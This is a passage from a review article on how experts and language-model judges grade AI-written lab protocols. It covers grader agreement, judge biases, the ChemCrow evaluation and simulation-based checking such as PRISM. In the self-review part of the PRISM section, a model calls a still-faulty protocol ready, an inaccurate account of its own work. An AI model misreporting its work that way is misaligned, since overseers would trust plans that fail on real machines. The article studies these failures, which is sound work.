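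A good overall correlation can also hide failures on single criteria. The paper reports correlations for each criterion only for the November version, whose feasibility scores had a correlation of −0.04 with those of both groups. This means little for the eight graders, because their average was mostly noise. But the three graders did share an opinion about which recipes were feasible, and the model's scores did not reflect it. The model did no better on equipment, where both groups agreed reasonably well.

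Part of the trouble with completeness may be that the judges answered a different question. The published definition is about whether the procedure is well organized and logically structured, but the model was prompted to judge whether it includes all the necessary steps in enough detail. A tidy procedure with a missing step would score well under the definition and badly under the prompt.

### Where the disagreement comes from

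Vague criteria are probably the easiest cause of disagreement to remove. Kim and colleagues define feasibility by asking, "Can this procedure be realistically executed in a lab?" One grader could give the furnace recipe a 5 because any laboratory with a stirrer and a furnace can carry it out, while another could give it a 1 because it probably won't produce the crystal. A rubric with separate scores for whether a procedure can be carried out and whether it would produce the intended result would prevent this misunderstanding.

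Clear wording may not be enough, though. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) studied a related task in which five experts graded 30 answers from AstraZeneca's drug-discovery assistant. The experts could see notes on what each answer should contain, and their agreement on completeness was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. On the other three criteria, kappa was only 0.12 to 0.27. One expert decided that a single answer fell short of the assistant's intended scope, while another found 13 that did. The experts could see the definitions throughout, so they probably needed to practice on shared examples before they started.

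Graders also differ over which omissions a competent reader can fill in. *LeMat-Synth (2025)*, which had eleven experts check 80 synthesis procedures that models had extracted from papers, notes that experts may infer plausible details. A microbiologist who reads "Incubate overnight at 37 °C" will usually shake the culture without being told. When Kim's graders checked a sample of the reference recipes, some treated missing characterization details as negligible while others took off marks. A rubric can settle much of this disagreement by naming the reader, such as a trained microbiologist or a robot, and listing what the author may leave out.

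Leniency is simpler to deal with. Practice on the same examples brings strict and lenient graders closer together, and if everyone grades the same protocols, a program can also subtract each grader's average. The intraclass correlation used here already ignores differences in leniency, so they can't explain the low figures in the table. Leniency matters more when different people grade different systems, because the system with the more lenient graders will look better.

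Disagreements that come from laboratory habits are harder to resolve. A scientist who always freezes bacteria in liquid nitrogen may distrust a protocol that uses a Styrofoam box, and one who uses the box may distrust liquid nitrogen. A rubric can accept both methods if someone knows that both work. When nobody knows the answer, as with the best concentration of glycerol, only an experiment would help, because graders can discuss the question until they agree and still be wrong.

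Neither a rubric nor a short training session can do much to help graders judge protocols outside their specialism. The AlchemyBench group that worked on thin films and transistors reported an average confidence of 1.90, compared with 4.47 for the most confident group. A detailed rubric might make such graders more consistent, but it wouldn't give them the knowledge to notice a mistake its author hadn't foreseen. It is better to send each protocol to people who have used the technique.

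Some disagreement would remain even then. Granqvist and colleagues showed their experts five questions twice, and the experts repeated their own scores only 82% of the time.

### Ranking models and grading one protocol

The closest biological counterpart is in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). Three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems for each of 34 requests, without knowing which system had written which. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.495. The paper calls this moderate, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33. This W corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.24 between pairs of scientists.

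Yet when Jiang and colleagues combined the rankings into one score per system, the order closely matched that of their automated rubric, with a correlation of 0.93. This can happen even when graders disagree, because individuals' odd preferences tend to cancel out over 34 requests and three people, while a real difference between two systems remains. The result supports using the rubric to rank these seven systems. The paper calls the rubric a reliable proxy for expert judgment, but the correlation doesn't show that the rubric can judge a single protocol.

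*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) allows a more direct comparison on a related task. It tested how well models plan simulated experiments to identify a reaction's mechanism. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 samples of reasoning, six from each of ten models. Their scores for how well the models predicted an experiment's result correlated at 0.94 when averaged by model, but only 0.65 for single answers.

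Averaging a model's scores doesn't always improve agreement. On how well the models designed the experiments, agreement was lower for the models' averages (0.60) than for single answers (0.73). The 0.60 is very uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.91) because it is based on only ten models. Many of the designs also received full marks, so the models' scores may have been too close to tell apart with six answers each.

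A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly even if its individual scores are unreliable. Such a benchmark is good enough for choosing a model, but much less useful to a scientist about to follow a particular protocol.

### When 92% means little

Agreement can also look high because it is defined generously. In another related task, from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal (2026)*, three experts read each of 24 research papers on a virus and breast cancer and answered questions about it. They reached consensus on 92% of the multiple-choice answers, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.34.

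Consensus meant that at least two of the three graders picked the same option. If three people choose at random among four options, at least two of them will match 62.5% of the time, and more often if some options are more popular than others. The research team argued that alpha was misleading with so few graders, since one differing answer changes it a lot, and devised its own measures.

This objection has some merit. Like kappa, alpha can be low despite high agreement when nearly all items get the same label. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards (2025)*, for example, model judges agreed over 90% of the time on whether research plans were free of ethical problems, but their kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were. In the cancer study, experts directly contradicted each other on only 1.2% of the multiple-choice answers. Still, the 92% figure considerably overstates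 their agreement, and the share of answers on which all three agreed would have been a better main figure to report.

### Grading with the source hidden

Experts may also grade differently when they know a model wrote the answer. In *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap*, Malikussaid and Nuha (2025) had five medicinal chemists rate a specialized chemistry model and human experts, then ran a separate comparison with the source hidden.

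| Quality | Model, source known | Model, blind | Human, source known | Human, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Synthetic feasibility | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Creativity | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

When the source was hidden, the model's scores fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points on every criterion, while the human scores barely changed. The human lead in accuracy and usefulness grew from 0.2 to 0.4 points, and the model's small leads in creativity and reasoning became small deficits. These figures contradict the paper's claim that hiding the source narrowed the gap between model and human.

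Perhaps the chemists were more generous to a model they could identify because they were impressed that it did so well. But the changes in score are no larger than the margins of error the paper gives for the model's scores, so they could also be chance. Randomly choosing which chemists learned the source of each answer would have made the test firmer. Blinding takes little effort and is worth doing anyway, although it works imperfectly if experts can recognize a model's style.

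### What to do with the disagreement

Averaging graders' scores is the usual choice and suits comparisons between models, but it can take many graders. If a single AlchemyBench grader's overall scores have an agreement of 0.21, a panel would need about 34 such graders to reach 0.90. At 23 minutes each, that is about 13 hours of work per recipe. Even a panel that large would not help with feasibility scores, because the eight graders showed no detectable agreement on feasibility.

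An average can also hide a fatal error that only one grader noticed. Suppose three scientists score version B of the frozen stock, which stores the tube at 80 °C, and two of them overlook the missing minus sign. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 average 3.7, which suggests a decent protocol with a few flaws. A majority vote would pass it outright. Granqvist and colleagues used a majority vote but let the lowest score win any ties, which gives critics slightly more weight.

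Adjudication is safer when somebody intends to use the protocol. In *oMeBench (2025)*, a test of reasoning about organic reactions, two chemists labelled each reaction independently, then discussed any disagreements with a third until they agreed. They rarely disagreed about the type of reaction (kappa 0.95), but that is closer to a factual question than feasibility is. In the frozen stock example, the dissenting grader would only have to point out the temperature.

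Graders who discuss their scores may defer to the most senior or most confident person, so researchers should keep the original scores. Three experts reviewed 30 of the decisions in *DMAIC-Bench (2026)*, a test of agents on data-analysis tasks. In six cases, the automatic scorer had marked an agent wrong although at least two experts found its conduct acceptable. The benchmark left its labels unchanged and recorded the disagreements as flags, so users can see where to be careful.

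The spread of scores is useful in its own right. A protocol that gets three 3s is probably mediocre, while one that gets 1, 3 and 5 needs another review.

### When a model judge matches a divided panel

Researchers often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling for model judges, since a judge can hardly be expected to match experts who disagree with each other. *What Users Cannot See (2026)*, a study of emotional support from chatbots, reports a kappa of 0.40 between two experts on one measure, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the experts' scores. According to the paper, this doesn't make the models better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. A fairer test would compare each expert with the average of the others, and the judge with that same average.

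Matching averages are even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues had two blinded experts score each output in a sample from their software, and the experts' average scores were within 1.8 percentage points of the model judges' on every task. But if a model judge and an expert each fail 20 of the same 100 protocols, their averages are identical even if they fail different protocols.

The cancer study counted a model as expert-like if adding its answers to the three experts' did not reduce their agreement. GPT-5 passed this test. But the test gets easier to pass as the experts agree less with each other, because adding an erratic grader barely lowers agreement that is already low.

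A model judge can agree closely with the expert majority and still be worse at finding errors. Suppose each of three experts has a 40% chance of noticing the missing minus sign in version B, independently of the others. At least two will notice it about 35% of the time, so the majority will pass the protocol about 65% of the time. A judge that never detects the error will therefore agree with the majority about 65% of the time, while one that always detects it will agree only about 35% of the time. Planting known errors, the control that BioPlanner lacked, would avoid this problem if researchers counted how many the experts and the judge each caught.

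## ChemCrow: when a model judge and chemists disagree

The evaluation of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, is an early case of a model judge and human experts reaching opposite verdicts on the same answers. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) built ChemCrow by connecting GPT-4 to 18 tools for jobs such as searching the literature, planning a synthesis and running it on a robot. To find out whether the tools helped, they had both chemists and a GPT-4 judge compare ChemCrow's answers with plain GPT-4's. The chemists preferred ChemCrow, but the judge preferred plain GPT-4.

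### Fourteen tasks and two kinds of grader

The 14 tasks covered planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. ChemCrow stopped one of them for safety reasons, so that task has no scores. Plain GPT-4 had no tools, only an instruction to act as an expert chemist.

Four expert chemists scored each answer on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how fully it completed the task, and chose the answer they preferred. Bran and colleagues shuffled the answers and added a final step that rewrote ChemCrow's output in the style of an ordinary assistant, because the chemists could have recognized it from its usual log of thoughts and actions.

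The judge, EvaluatorGPT, was a separate copy of GPT-4 instructed to act as a teacher grading students. It graded each answer on whether it addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, then listed strengths and weaknesses.

The chemists gave ChemCrow higher average scores on all three criteria, and its advantage was clearest on the harder tasks. They preferred plain GPT-4 on a few easy tasks where GPT-4 could rely on memory, such as making paracetamol or the insect repellent DEET, so they weren't just rewarding answers that came from the tools. EvaluatorGPT, by contrast, gave plain GPT-4 the higher average.

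The comparison was small, and ChemCrow's answers varied between runs. When the team repeated one task five times, ChemCrow misinterpreted a product twice. The small size and the variation make it uncertain how much better ChemCrow was, but they can't explain why the model judge and the chemists disagreed, since both graded the same answers.

### A plan for the wrong molecule

One task was to synthesize Takemoto's organocatalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up certain reactions and favors one of two mirror-image products. ChemCrow proposed joining two halves of the molecule in a single step and gave the solvent, temperature, time and quantities.

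Plain GPT-4 proposed a six-step plan that put protecting groups (temporary caps) on reactive parts of the starting materials, built two larger pieces, joined them and then removed the protecting groups. Bran and colleagues found that the protecting groups were unnecessary, that other steps led away from the target, and that one step might disturb the arrangement of atoms that gives the catalyst its handedness. The names of the molecules often didn't match the reactions described. A reader who knows little chemistry can spot one error, because the last step uncovers an alcohol group and the target molecule doesn't have one.

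EvaluatorGPT still gave this plan the higher grade, writing that it "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" and "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". It counted the protecting groups as a strength, although they served no purpose.

Laboratory evidence supports the chemists. ChemCrow also had a robot make the catalyst by joining the same two halves, and the product had the expected mass. This is good evidence that the halves join as planned, though a mass measurement can't confirm the molecule's handedness.

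### Grading without the knowledge to check

Bran and colleagues think EvaluatorGPT was swayed by fluency and apparent completeness. To find the error in the six-step plan, a judge has to work out which molecule exists after each step and compare the last one with the target. GPT-4 couldn't do this reliably in 2023, since it often failed even to convert a chemical name into a structure. A judge that can't check the chemistry can still assess how the answer reads. People who write fluently about protecting groups usually understand them, but a language model can use the vocabulary correctly in a plan that makes no sense, so fluency is a much weaker guide to correctness when a model wrote the plan.

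The same could happen with the frozen stock of *E. coli*. Suppose version B, which stores the tube at 80 °C, had a heading for each stage, a paragraph about ice crystals and the instruction "Store at 80 °C to preserve membrane integrity". A judge that failed to detect that 80 °C would kill the cells might well score it above the correct five-line reference.

Two differences between the graders complicate the ChemCrow case. The chemists' answer sheets showed molecules as drawings, where an extra alcohol group is much easier to spot than in a long chemical name. The chemists also scored correct chemistry separately, while EvaluatorGPT's instructions asked more loosely about the thought process. A better prompt might have narrowed the disagreement. Simple self-preference is a less likely cause, because the judge's underlying model, GPT-4, wrote both answers, including ChemCrow's.

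Bran and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was unusable as a judge wherever facts matter. Fourteen tasks and one prompt are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the organocatalyst example is hard to dismiss. Later studies have separately measured several biases that can't be told apart in a single case like this.

### Length and confident style

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favor longer text regardless of its content. Style bias is a tendency to favor text that looks or sounds authoritative. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured both in five models current in 2025. For length, the judges compared 50 short answers with versions that were on average 2.8 times as long but added no facts. For style, they compared plain prose with the same content formatted with headings, bullets and bold type, with each pair presented in both orders.

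The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the longer or formatted text minus the share that favored the other text. An unbiased judge would score 0, and one that always chose the longer or formatted text would score 1.

| Judge | Longer text | Formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
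| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the judges favored padded text, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter text, so a correction that suits one judge could make another worse.

Length is hard to score in a protocol because a short one may be missing something. On 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and the judges correctly chose the complete version 88 to 100% of the time. The judges could therefore detect missing content, but some also rewarded words that added nothing. Training a model on a judge's scores can encourage this padding. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, plans grew much longer during early training runs, and the team began to penalize any plan over 750 words. A fixed limit would suit protocols badly because some need five steps and others need ninety.

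Some preference for formatting may be justified, because numbered steps are easier to follow at a bench. Two people compared 30 of Soumik's pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The human baseline is weak, since one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. But the gap between the people and those four judges is large, and it's easy to put all protocols into the same layout before grading. This wouldn't remove the effect of confident wording, which the experiment didn't test and which may have mattered more in the ChemCrow case.

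### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer or score option because of where it appears in the prompt. Soumik's judges showed almost no preference for either position when they compared two identical answers.

A judge that grades one protocol at a time can still have position bias, because the rubric gives it a list of scores to choose from. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models grade each text ten times on a five-point scale. They rearranged the options so that every score appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to unbiased.

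When a judge scored several criteria at once, their order also affected the scores. Moving a criterion to another place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over the ten arrangements instead of using only the usual order, the top-ranked of four candidates changed for 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because a judge that gives whole-number scores will often give two candidates the same score.

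A protocol rubric normally lists its options from worst to best, such as 0, 1 and 2 in BenchBench-Protocol. A judge that tends to pick the last option would then give full credit too often. If it did so equally for every protocol, the ranking would not change, but more bad protocols would reach a pass mark than intended.

### Self-preference

When Claude Opus 5 was the second grader in BenchBench-Protocol, it raised its own scores about twice as much as those of other models, and self-preference is one possible reason. Better judges are not necessarily less partial. Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong link between a judge's ability and its self-preference.

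Judges may also favor machine-written text. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked model judges to rate hypotheses from scientists' own papers and hypotheses that language models had written about the same research questions. On a scale from 1 to 9, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the scientists' 4.36. DeepSeek-R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20. The human experts in the study rated only the models' hypotheses, so the study has no independent evidence on whether the judges were wrong. Still, a gap of more than two points would be a serious problem if it also appeared when a judge compared a model's protocol with a human-written one.

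### High scores for almost everything

Bao and colleagues also found a different bias, in which a judge's scores bunch together in the upper middle of the scale. To compare judges with human experts, they invited scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. After removing careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The study covered research ideas, not protocols, but two of its scales, feasibility and the probability of being true, are close to what a protocol grader needs to judge.

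Three model judges received the same rubric as the scientists. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the judges rated nearly everything acceptable. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale.

A program could fix bunched scores by stretching them over the whole scale, but only if they were in the right order. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. Bao and colleagues also tested whether judges could pick the better of two ideas rated by the same scientist. An OpenAI model that searched the web before scoring picked the more feasible idea only 41% of the time, partly because judges often gave both ideas nearly identical scores.

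Judges may do better on protocols than on ideas, because whether bacteria survive at 80 °C is a fact, while how promising an idea is depends partly on taste. But bunched scores would be harmful here too. If a judge gives 8 out of 10 to every protocol that looks competent and 7 to version B, it has detected a problem, but a pass mark of 7 would still let version B through.

### Criteria that experts accept and judges reject

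Judges can also be too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts and three model judges graded plans for 100 machine-learning research goals, one criterion at a time. The judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time when most of the experts said a plan failed a criterion, but only 22 to 49% of the time when most of them said it met the criterion.

These figures make a judge's objections hard to use. Suppose experts would accept 80 of 100 criteria, and a judge rejects 48 of those (60%) and 19 of the other 20. A scientist who followed up all 67 objections would find nearly all the faults but spend most of the effort on mistaken objections.

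The research team thinks the judges and experts treated partly met criteria differently. The experts were generally lenient and counted a criterion as met if the plan addressed it at all. Under the paper's usual grading prompt, a criterion fails if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven general rules, for example by being vague or poorly justified. If the criterion "mixes the culture with glycerol to a final 15 to 25%" came with a rule that every step needs a justification, a judge could reject even the reference protocol for the frozen stock.

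Strict grading also occurs with other prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on seven sets of texts with graded scales, including learners' essays and chatbot replies. On six of the seven, three language models from different companies gave lower average scores than the human raters. Judges may therefore be lenient when they give a general impression and strict when they work through detailed criteria, though the studies used different models and material. Before a team can correct a judge's scores, it has to find out whether they are too high or too low on its own rubric.

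### Changing the prompt

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik found that on ordinary chat answers, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels from 63.5% to 68.2% and made less difference to the other four judges. On a second set, where one answer is clearly better but the other has attractive distractions, it lowered agreement for all five judges, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3%.

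How ties were treated probably explains much of the difference. People called about a quarter of the chat pairs ties, so a judge that produced more ties could agree with them more often. In the second set, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Comparing a sound protocol with version B is more like the second set. It would be safer to treat conflicting verdicts as a reason to ask a scientist than as evidence that the two protocols are equally good.

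Step-by-step reasoning helped some judges on the set with distractions. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 74% to 87% when it had to write out an analysis before giving its verdict, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change.

A few random arrangements of the score options are enough. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over three arrangements gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten gave, while grading ten times with the same arrangement gave only 8%. The improvement was mainly in judges that started with a strong bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but showing it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

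Grading one criterion at a time removes any effect from the order of the criteria. It should also reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. For example, clear writing might be less likely to raise a protocol's score for storage temperature. Rao and Callison-Burch compared this approach with giving judges the whole rubric at once, and found that separate grading cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and left the main patterns in the judges' errors unchanged. Separate grading can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks, but it is still worth doing for an important protocol.

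### When several judges make the same mistake

Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution against self-preference. A panel of judges from several families is a stronger precaution and, in principle, should also be more accurate. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, and all three will be wrong on fewer than 1% of protocols. But if they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time and all three will be wrong on the other 20% of protocols, so a unanimous verdict will be no more reliable than one judge's.

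Rao and Callison-Burch measured how close real judges come to this worst case. They started with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales, 84 in total, and looked at the verdicts of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent mistakes would have matched about 50% of the time, because some wrong answers are common anyway.

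These 84 cases probably exaggerate the problem. On the sets with several human raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed, so some of those answers may have been reasonable opinions. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected on every set, by 9 to 34 percentage points. A second model of the same type as Jev showed the same pattern on six of the seven sets.

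No panel that Rao and Callison-Burch tested was significantly more accurate than its best single judge, and a panel can do worse. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compared three judges' choices between pairs of research plans with the experts' majority choice. Kappa was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking, 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4. It was 0.30 for the judges' majority vote, because the two weaker judges could outvote the best one.

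Models probably share mistakes partly because they are trained on much the same text. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that human raters may follow conventions that the written rubric leaves out. In a protocol, several judges might miss the missing minus sign because each was trained on thousands of protocols that mention −80 °C freezers, and so processes the sentence as if the sign were there. Adding a fourth language model wouldn't help much. A scientist, or a program that checks each temperature against a permitted range, is more likely to make different mistakes.

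### Answer keys and expert scores

Supplying a reference gives the judge some of the knowledge it lacks. If EvaluatorGPT had seen the one-step route to Takemoto's catalyst, it might have questioned the need for six steps. The direct evidence for this remedy is modest. In one experiment, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained a small model with a grader that could see a reference solution. After training, the model's plans met 21.7% of the criteria, compared with 20.0% when the grader had no reference. The experiment measured what the small model learned and did not test how accurately the grader scored.

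A reference can also be poor. Another model had summarized the reference solutions from published papers, and when Claude Sonnet 4 graded these summaries, they met only 24.1% of the criteria. The team attributes the low score to important details missing from the summaries, though the judge's strictness may also have contributed. A judge that follows its reference too closely will also mark down valid alternatives, such as version A of the frozen stock. Telling the judge to accept other valid methods might help, but only if it can recognize them.

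Calibration uses expert scores to correct a judge's scores. The simplest method adds the difference between the experts' average and the judge's average to every score the judge gives. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges were least accurate, relative to human raters, on the criteria they graded most harshly, and that this link disappeared after such a correction. A constant shift can correct uniform strictness, but it can't separate versions A and B if the judge gives them the same score, because both scores change by the same amount.

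A more ambitious approach is to train the judge on expert ratings. Bao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on scientists' preferences between pairs of research ideas. The biology version's choice matched the scientist's 62% of the time on which idea was more feasible and 67% of the time on which was more likely to be true. The best general-purpose scoring model they tested reached 53% and 55%. For comparison, two independent reviewers of conference papers preferred the same paper 61% of the time, although this is a loose benchmark because papers differ from research ideas.

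Of the remedies here, this one has the strongest evidence of bringing a judge closer to experts, but it needs many of them. It used thousands of scientists, while AlchemyBench had eight people grade 20 recipes. The ratings also have to measure the right quality. A model trained only on novelty judged feasibility correctly just 41 to 49% of the time, so a judge trained on how clear or useful scientists find a protocol might learn little about whether it works.

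### Judges since GPT-4

EvaluatorGPT's results are no longer good evidence of what model judges can do. Current judges usually reason before they answer and have far more chemistry knowledge than GPT-4 had in 2023, so one would probably detect the extra alcohol group in the Takemoto plan. The comparison would be inexpensive to rerun, but a success would be hard to interpret because the flawed plan and the criticism of it have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

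Despite these improvements, judges still share mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests from September and October 2026, the higher-priced models GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated 95% of Jev's most confident errors. More reasoning didn't help either, since the cheaper judges repeated 97% at high effort. Xu and colleagues also found that extra reasoning did not reliably remove position bias, though they tested this on only two open models.

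The main gap in the evidence is that these studies did not use laboratory protocols. Soumik's judges compared answers to general questions, Xu and colleagues' judges graded chat answers, stories and summaries, and Bao and colleagues studied hypotheses. AlchemyBench compared model judges with people on synthesis recipes, and a later experiment compared a judge's scores with measured purity for 240 solid-state syntheses, but neither isolated the effect of length, layout or confident wording.

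A team could test this by writing each of 100 correct protocols in a plain and a polished style, then copying both versions and adding the same fatal error to each copy. A good judge would score both correct versions above both faulty ones. A judge that often scored the polished faulty version above the plain correct one would be making the same mistake as EvaluatorGPT.

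## PRISM, LabCompiler and BioPRM: checking a protocol before anyone runs it

A scientist with a new protocol usually has no reference to compare it with, and a panel of model judges may share the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Three systems from 2026 check a protocol without a reference. PRISM turns the steps into robot commands and runs them in a simulated laboratory. LabCompiler repairs errors in the text, then tests whether laboratory devices could carry out the steps. BioPRM labels each step as correct or wrong. Developers still needed answer keys to measure how well these checks work.

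### A collision in a simulated laboratory

In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested their system mainly on PCR, a routine method that copies DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Language models first write a plan in ordinary English and may correct it up to three times. The team scored each plan on six criteria when the prompt supplied the volumes and the well layout (wells are the small cups in a plastic plate), and on eight when the prompt gave mainly the goal. The criteria include correct volumes, suitable pipettes and exactly three heating steps.

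A language model then translates the plan into commands for a pipetting robot, a robotic arm, and machines that seal, heat and read the plate. The laboratory's control software checks that every named machine exists and supports the requested action. If so, the commands run in a three-dimensional simulation of the laboratory. The run stops if the arm hits something, reaches for a plate that isn't there or is told to move beyond its range. The language model then receives a description of the problem in English and tries again.

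The scores for plans and commands are F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + surplus + missing)

The plan scores in the table come from a setup in which several agents with different roles draft and criticize the plan.

| Model | Plan, details given | Plan, mainly the goal | First set of commands | Simulation runs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 2 |
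| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | not tested | not tested | 0.82 | 3 |

GPT-5 was almost certain to get a perfect score in the first column, because the team used its plan as the reference after a biologist had validated it. Apart from GPT-5, only Claude Opus 4.1 reached a fully correct plan within three rounds, and only in one of four setups. Some of the remaining faults departed from a required sentence format, which wouldn't harm an experiment.

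The paper also states that the team of agents was more accurate than a single model for most of the models other than GPT-5, but its own scores contradict this. The single model did better in five of eight comparisons, the agents did better in two, and one was a tie.

The commands are a better test of what simulation adds. Five of the six models failed their first run because they did not open the heating machine and the plate reader before moving the plate in. Claude Opus 4.1 got 16 of the 18 commands right and left out only the two that open these machines, for an F1 of 32/34, or 0.94. Despite this high score, the simulator rejects the commands because they would push a plate into a closed machine.

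Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both omissions after an error message about one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported omission and then failed again at the other machine. The number of runs therefore depends on how a model responds to feedback as well as on how many errors it made.

### A sealed plate and a harder protocol

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed the simulation on its third run with a protocol that left out removing the plate's seal before measurement. The seal must be off for the plate reader to give correct results, but leaving it on doesn't cause a collision. A researcher noticed the omission, and the model corrected it when told.

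Hsu and colleagues state that their simulator does not model liquids, chemical reactions or biological processes. This limitation is clearest in their second test, on Cell Painting, a method that stains several parts of a cell with fluorescent dyes. Its protocol is much longer than the PCR one, with many additions and washes that must happen in the right order. Yet all six models passed the simulation at the first attempt. The simulation was easier than the PCR one because most of the difficulty in Cell Painting is in handling liquids, which the simulator does not model, and the plate visits fewer machines. The simulator's pass rate therefore reflects how complicated the robots' movements are more than how difficult the biology is.

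The team did not run the Cell Painting protocol because the laboratory had no automatic plate washer or suitable microscope, so a biologist reviewed it instead. The team did run a PCR protocol on the real robots, and the wells with template DNA gave strong signals while the control wells stayed at baseline. This supports the claim that a protocol that passes in simulation can also work on real machines, but the evidence is one short protocol for a standard kit.

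### Asking a model to find its own mistakes

A simulated laboratory takes work to build, and it may not be needed if a model can find the same errors by rereading its answer. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that left two plates in the same plate reader. On review, the model identified the conflict and moved one plate, but this blocked a position that the other plate needed. It identified that problem too and found a free place. It then described the protocol as ready, although the robot would still have pushed plates, some in the wrong orientation, into closed machines. This was a single trial with one model, but the simulator reliably catches the kinds of errors that the model missed.

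Having a separate model check translations can improve their accuracy if the checker is strict enough. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate 30 protocols for ELISA, a method that measures a substance using antibodies. Another model checked each translation and could send it back, with at most three attempts allowed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the checking, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. When GPT-5 or Llama 4 Maverick did the checking, accuracy hardly changed because they accepted wrong translations too readily.

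Choi and colleagues conclude that correction works when the feedback comes from a different model, but their results show only that the choice of checker matters. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick were no more useful when checking other models' work than when checking their own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never checked its own, so the results leave open whether self-checking is the problem.

GPT-4.1-nano was the weakest translator, yet the best checker eventually passed about 40% of its translations. The model's average accuracy after correction was only about 0.13. Even if all of its correct output had been in the translations that passed, those would have averaged only about 0.33. The share of protocols that pass a model's check is therefore a poor measure of how many are correct.

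### Breaking good protocols on purpose

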